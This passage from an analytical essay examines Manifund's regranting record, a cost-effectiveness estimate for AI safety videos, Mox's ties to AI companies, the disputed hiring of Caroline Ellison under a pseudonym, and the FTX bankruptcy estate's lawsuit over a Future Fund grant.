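The Future Fund did look for harm, briefly. It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and its staff screened their choices mainly for downsides, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. (The fund had set aside over $100 million, which may be where Manifund's higher figure comes from.)

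The staff said they had done better than expected at avoiding harmful grants. They had turned down a few that looked harmful or inappropriate, and thought they might have lost some good ones by being careful. Without regranting, they would not have known about most of the grants. Regranting also took less than half as much of their time per dollar as their open call for applications.

This is the best evidence for Chen's side, because people who were looking for harm found little of it. But the staff were assessing their own programme only a few months after it began, before most of the projects could have done much good or harm. They also estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. Because 11 grants made up $23 million of the $31 million, we can infer little from the 80% estimate about the 110 grants under $50,000.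 Those grants came to $2 million, but even a small grant can fund a dangerous idea. The fund planned a more systematic review for October, and FTX collapsed in November.

More than half of the fund's regrantors had made no grants. Stewart thinks regranting usually goes wrong because regrantors spend too little. He guesses that doing it well takes at least a fifth of a person's working time, and successful people usually have better uses for that time. If so, the typical regrantor is very different from the reckless enthusiast that the unilateralist's curse brings to mind.

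Manifund's regrantors spent $2.0 million of the 2025 programme's $2.1 million budget over about 15 months. By a rough sum of the listed grants, Nanda and Joel Becker together gave about $800,000 while two others gave $100 each, so a programme with many regrantors can still depend heavily on a few people's judgement.

Becker's experience also weakens one of the main arguments for regranting, that people with good contacts will find projects nobody else can see. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that his network and private knowledge had mattered little. Only one of his grants came from asking around, and only one from something he knew privately. The grant based on private knowledge was $7,200 for five weeks of Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested the welfare of one of Anthropic's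 models, so one such grant may be enough to justify a small budget.

### Putting a number on AI safety videos

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, complained in Manifund's newsletter that AI safety funders rarely publish estimates of cost-effectiveness. He tried to estimate it himself, starting with YouTube videos because the data were easy to get. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar.

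He multiplied each video's views by its length and by 33%, his estimate of the average share of a video that people watch. Where creators sent him their own figures, he used those. He counted the creators' time as a cost, even if they were unpaid, and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. For example, a hypothetical 15-minute video with a million views comes to about 5 million viewer-minutes. If it cost $50,000, that is about 100 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

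Subtracting income makes sense for a donor, but it means a video's score can rise without anyone watching more. If the same video earned $40,000 from advertising, its score would jump to about 500, and a channel that broke even would have no finite score. A minute of watching may change nobody's mind, so the score's usefulness depends mostly on the quality adjustment, which is a matter of judgement. That adjustment would also have to be negative for a video that misled people or put them off the subject. Abramovitch had funded videos himself, and Manifund was considering a fellowship for video makers, so neither was a neutral judge. Still, he published a method that other people can check and correct, which most funders in the field haven't done.

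### Mox and the AI companies

Some critics think Mox helps the wrong people. When Mox was new, Austin described it in *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF* as a "weekend office" where staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR could work and mingle. He also said he was talking to Epoch about taking space there. Chris Leong, who had given Mox a small donation, suggested that he reconsider after what had happened with Mechanize, a startup that former Epoch staff founded to automate work.

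Chen replied that both groups had gone elsewhere, but that he would have been happy to have them. He said that he and Mox were "not very doom-y" and believed there were many ways to do good. Leong thought this missed the point. He worried that safety researchers who shared an office with such people might let slip something useful for building more capable AI. He said OpenAI wouldn't share an office with a competitor either, however much it liked the people. He didn't mind Epoch staff coming to a conference, but the exchange left him more pessimistic about Mox.

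Leong described a risk but didn't point to any actual leak. Such leaks would be very hard to trace, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

Chen has also had to defend renting rooms to the leading AI companies. He says Mox charges clients according to what they can pay and how far it shares their aims, so the companies' fees help subsidise other users, including people organising protests. Mox expected events of all kinds to bring in only about 10% of its revenue in 2026, so the subsidy from company retreats is probably modest. Chen thinks much of what the companies do is valuable. He said it would be reasonable for someone else to open a venue that refused to work with them. He said he probably wouldn't fund it himself, but would gladly recommend it to people who wanted a venue like that.

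## The hiring of Caroline Ellison and the dispute over trust

Chen's most disputed decision was about a job, not a grant. Caroline Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that secretly received billions of dollars belonging to customers of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. After both firms collapsed she pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy, as Derschowitz (2026) recounts in *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*

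Ellison then testified for three days against FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, she said that Alameda had taken about $14 billion of customers' assets and later repaid some of it. She admitted misleading lenders, the public and her own employees, but testified that Bankman-Fried had kept control of major decisions. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison, and she to two. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, dates her release to January 2026.

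### How "Carol" joined Manifund

Chen liked Ellison's blog and invited her to Manifest, a forecasting festival, because he wanted to meet her. She came to his booth and asked about working for him. She began a work trial on 13 July, about six months after her release, and went full-time on 10 August. Calling herself Carol, she wrote for Manifund's newsletter, helped its users and worked on its code. Readers who argued with Carol about "Don't default to nonprofit" didn't know who she was until 11 September, when she and Chen announced the hire.

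Chen said he hired Ellison partly because Manifund was short of staff and he didn't want to turn away a capable person. She knew finance, and she had already built a tool that compared Manifund's records and found several wrongly entered transactions, worth between five and six figures. He also felt he owed something to the FTX Future Fund, which had given Manifold seed money and paid for the retreat that drew him into EA. He said FTX had done wrong, and that its collapse had hurt him as a customer. But he believed in redemption, and thought Ellison had earned a chance by admitting her faults, helping to repay creditors and serving her sentence.

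He apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a "minor deception", and accepted that it had compromised Manifund's transparency. He still thought it had been the right choice, since famous people often work under other names.

Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why some people wouldn't want to work with her. She was grateful to Chen for judging her on her current work. She had used the pseudonym because she didn't want to go through a public announcement and then lose the job a month later. That explains the secrecy during her trial period, but she and Chen kept her identity secret for another month after she got the job. During that month, donors trusted the charity with their money without knowing that half its staff had recently been in prison for financial fraud.

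Chen had also pledged a donation to Ellison over her blogging. When a commenter on the EA Forum brought this up, he said the pledge had been partly a joke and partly "a bit of misdirection", and that she was never going to take the money. This further concealment is minor, but it makes the apology for a single minor deception look incomplete.

### The objections

Zachary Robinson made the most thorough case against the hire. He heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, and had taken over the US arm of Effective Ventures, a group of EA charities, to lead it through the FTX crisis. He wrote that the charities he worked with during that period had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work because they had trusted Ellison and her colleagues.

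Robinson said he believed in second chances, and he had once briefly managed a criminal justice reform programme for CG. But he thought trust "has to be earned, not simply extended", especially by someone asking for it from the community she had harmed. Ellison had gone very quickly from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over other people's money. Robinson objected to the decision itself as well as to the bad publicity. At CEA, he wrote, a recent fraud conviction would rule someone out of a finance role even if nobody outside heard about it.

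He thought Ellison should have known that taking the job would hurt others, and he saw her willingness to take it as a bad sign. He said she and Chen had made the decision unilaterally and had used up trust that belonged to everyone. He accepted that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire whom it liked. But he said CEA was equally free to decide whom it promoted, and that it would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future.

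Cate Hall, commenting on the announcement, also expected the damage to spread to other EA organisations and said the hire showed "truly terrible judgment". Another commenter, Electrace, noted that many of Chen's reasons were personal rather than business reasons. Chen liked Ellison's writing, felt a debt to FTX and wanted to help her redeem herself. Electrace thought anyone in the job should be expected, at a minimum, to build a tool to catch bad transactions, especially now that AI can write the code. Electrace also asked whether Chen had advertised the post or considered anyone else.

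Chen later said he might have botched the explanation. He said his debt to the Future Fund had made him willing to consider a convicted and unpopular candidate, but he decided to hire Ellison after interviewing her, watching her work and thinking about what Manifund lacked. This explains his reasoning better, but it doesn't show that she was better than the person he would have found by advertising.

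### The case for the hire

Chen gives the fullest defence of the hire, and the critics concede parts of it. Piancey wrote that there is nothing wrong with hiring a criminal, especially one you believe has reformed. Ellison pleaded guilty, testified for the prosecution and served her time, which is most of what a court can ask of an offender. Chen had also watched her work for four weeks before offering her the job, so he knew more about her than most employers learn from an interview.

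Outsiders can check some of this. Manifund publishes its code, its finances and much of its data, and Chen invited people to look through Ellison's code changes and her comments on the site. He also pointed out that both he and Ellison had very strong reasons not to repeat FTX's mistakes. More strangers will be hoping to find fault with them than with most people in charity finance.

Robinson's position is also hard to apply. He hoped Ellison would find good ways to use her skills, but he thought finance and philanthropy, the fields she knows, were the wrong places to earn back trust. He said she hadn't done the work, but he didn't say what the work was or how long it should take, and without such a standard a second chance may never come.

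The problem with the defence is that FTX didn't fail for lack of skill. Two months of good work shows that Ellison is competent, which few people doubted, but much less about what she would do under pressure. By her own account, she went along with a boss who made the big decisions. The safest job for someone with that history is one where other people can check the boss. Nothing suggests that Chen would ask her to do anything improper, but he wrote on 12 September that Manifund had been "just me" before she joined, and a two-person charity has few ways to stop its head from making a bad decision.

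### Chen's replies and the Hanania comparison

Chen, posting as Austin, replied to Robinson on the EA Forum that CEA's steps were "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He hoped to win back CEA's trust eventually. He added that Manifund was a tiny part of EA and that he hadn't expected one of its hires to represent the whole movement.

Manifund's small size doesn't limit the harm much, because Ellison is much better known than Manifund. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which criticised how EA spends its money, opened with a photograph of Ellison and a caption about Manifund hiring her. The article focuses on CG, which had nothing to do with the hire. However, EA would have had some bad publicity over FTX that autumn even without the hire, because Netflix had made an eight-part drama about FTX, *The Altruists*, with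 Ellison as a main character. Derschowitz was writing about her because of the series.

One critic compared the hire to Chen's decision to invite Richard Hanania to Manifest. Hanania is a political commentator whose past writing on race made him a divisive guest. Chen hadn't thought of the parallel, but said he felt somewhat vindicated about Hanania, who had since supported EA causes such as shrimp welfare, defended immigration, spoken against racism and criticised Donald Trump. Chen still found some of his posts distasteful. He didn't claim much credit for the change, though he thought Hanania had reconsidered some views on trans people after meeting a trans person at Manifest. He mostly offered the case as a sign that he had judged Hanania accurately before others did.

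This is one success, picked by the person who made the bet, so it is weak evidence about his judgement. The two bets also differ, because a festival guest can offend people or keep them away but has no access to the accounts. Even if Hanania has improved as much as Chen thinks, the people who disliked sharing an event with him were still worse off because of a choice Chen had made for them.

### The lawsuit over the Future Fund's grant

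Manifund was already in a legal dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate, which can try to recover money FTX gave away before the bankruptcy and use it to repay creditors. The estate sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000. In July 2025 it added Manifund as a defendant and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000, as Piancey reported. The extra million may be the seed money that the Future Fund put into Manifold.

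The disputed $500,000 was the grant that let Manifold's traders turn their winnings into gifts to charity. In his forum replies, Austin said that Manifund had run the programme for about two years and passed on most of the money. The largest amounts were about $61,000 to GiveWell, which recommends charities, $38,000 to LTFF and $27,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities. Manifund offered to return what was left, but the estate didn't settle on those terms.

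People who had received FTX money were arguing about whether to return it long before Ellison's hire. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* discusses a post that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the week FTX failed. Yudkowsky argued that people who had already done the work they were paid for had no moral duty to give the money back. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* makes a similar argument about two grants worth $33,000. The blogger had spent 80% of the money before the theft came to light and wanted to give up only the rest.

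Manifund's offer follows the same principle, but the timing makes the principle harder to apply. Manifold applied for the grant in March 2022 and FTX collapsed that November, so at most eight months of the two-year programme came before the collapse. When Manifund gave money away after the collapse, it knew the creditors might want that money. The amount of the grant left in November 2022 therefore matters more than the amount left when the estate sued.

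Other charities settled by returning different shares of their FTX money. Effective Ventures paid the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4.2 million and returned about $1.7 million, by Chen's figures, and may have spent another $600,000 on lawyers. At Lightcone's rate of about 40%, Manifund would owe roughly $200,000 on the $500,000 grant. It could pay that, but not the full $500,000, from the roughly $400,000 Chen had estimated it held in unrestricted money.

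After the hire became public, a forum member proposed that Manifund repay the whole $500,000. Chen found it odd that Manifund should pay the full sum even if the estate agreed to accept less. But he was "pretty open" to paying it if that meant Manifund could work with Ellison in a role the community endorsed. He was also considering a personal donation to help settle the case. He worried that most people would keep avoiding Manifund anyway, though he took the proposal as some evidence that they wouldn't, and he set up a poll to find out.

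Chen's condition links paying FTX's former customers to hiring Ellison, but any moral claim they have to the money doesn't depend on who works at Manifund. If they have no such claim, paying them would mainly be a way to buy goodwill for the hire. Piancey thought it looked bad in any case that Chen had praised Ellison for helping to repay creditors while his own charity was in court against them.

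### Where things stood in December 2026

Ellison still appeared to work at Manifund. On 23 November, Jacobin described her as a recent addition to Manifund's administrative staff, though Chen had said earlier that her future role depended partly on her own plans. The lawsuit had no known settlement, and Chen had expected it to last for months at least.

Chen had feared much worse, writing on X the day after the announcement that it "might be lights out for Manifund". *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) quoted the post and called the fallout catastrophic. But Manifund was still running in late November, and Mox was still hosting events. Chen has since written that Mox received $813,000, mentioning the sum alongside its application to Lightcone Commons, so some of the field's funders were apparently still willing to pay for his work. CEA is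 the clearest example of a partner that pulled back, but it is harder to tell how many donors quietly left.

### A good bet, and whose bet it was

Whether the hire was a good bet for Manifund depends on how much Ellison adds and how likely her presence is to force it to close. Suppose she makes Manifund more useful by a fraction *g* but brings a chance *p* that it has to close. Hiring her raises Manifund's expected usefulness if (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1. If the chance of closing is 10%, she has to make Manifund just over 11% more useful, which seems quite possible for the second person on a staff of two.

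But Manifund could have hired someone else. If another candidate would have added 10% with no risk of closing the charity, Ellison would have to add more than 22% to be the better choice. So Electrace's question about other candidates is the most damaging to Chen's case, even for readers who think Ellison has changed and does good work.

Even if the hire works out well for Manifund, Manifund may not have been entitled to take the risk, because it gets the employee while other EA organisations share the damage to their reputation. The hire also fits the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor with the most favourable view of a risky action is the one who takes it. Many organisations could have hired Ellison, and the one that did was run by a man who loved her blog and felt indebted to FTX's fund.

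Ellison was already working on trial, so Chen could have talked the hire over first, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise, by spending a few weeks asking CEA and Manifund's main donors what they thought before he made the job permanent. He might still have hired her, perhaps in a role further from the money. Giving every EA organisation a veto would go too far, since hardly anyone with a serious conviction would ever get a job. But the pseudonym meant that most of the people who would share the harm couldn't object until afterwards.

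Chen does want some way to settle such disputes. In a November LessWrong post, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what the Future Fund and the people around it had got wrong in 2022. Chen answered that the major errors were things people had failed to do. In the same discussion, he called for an "AI safety court" that would hear complaints about people in the field and publish its verdicts and reasons, so that events and workspaces could use them. He didn't say whether employers should have to consult it before making a hire like Ellison's.
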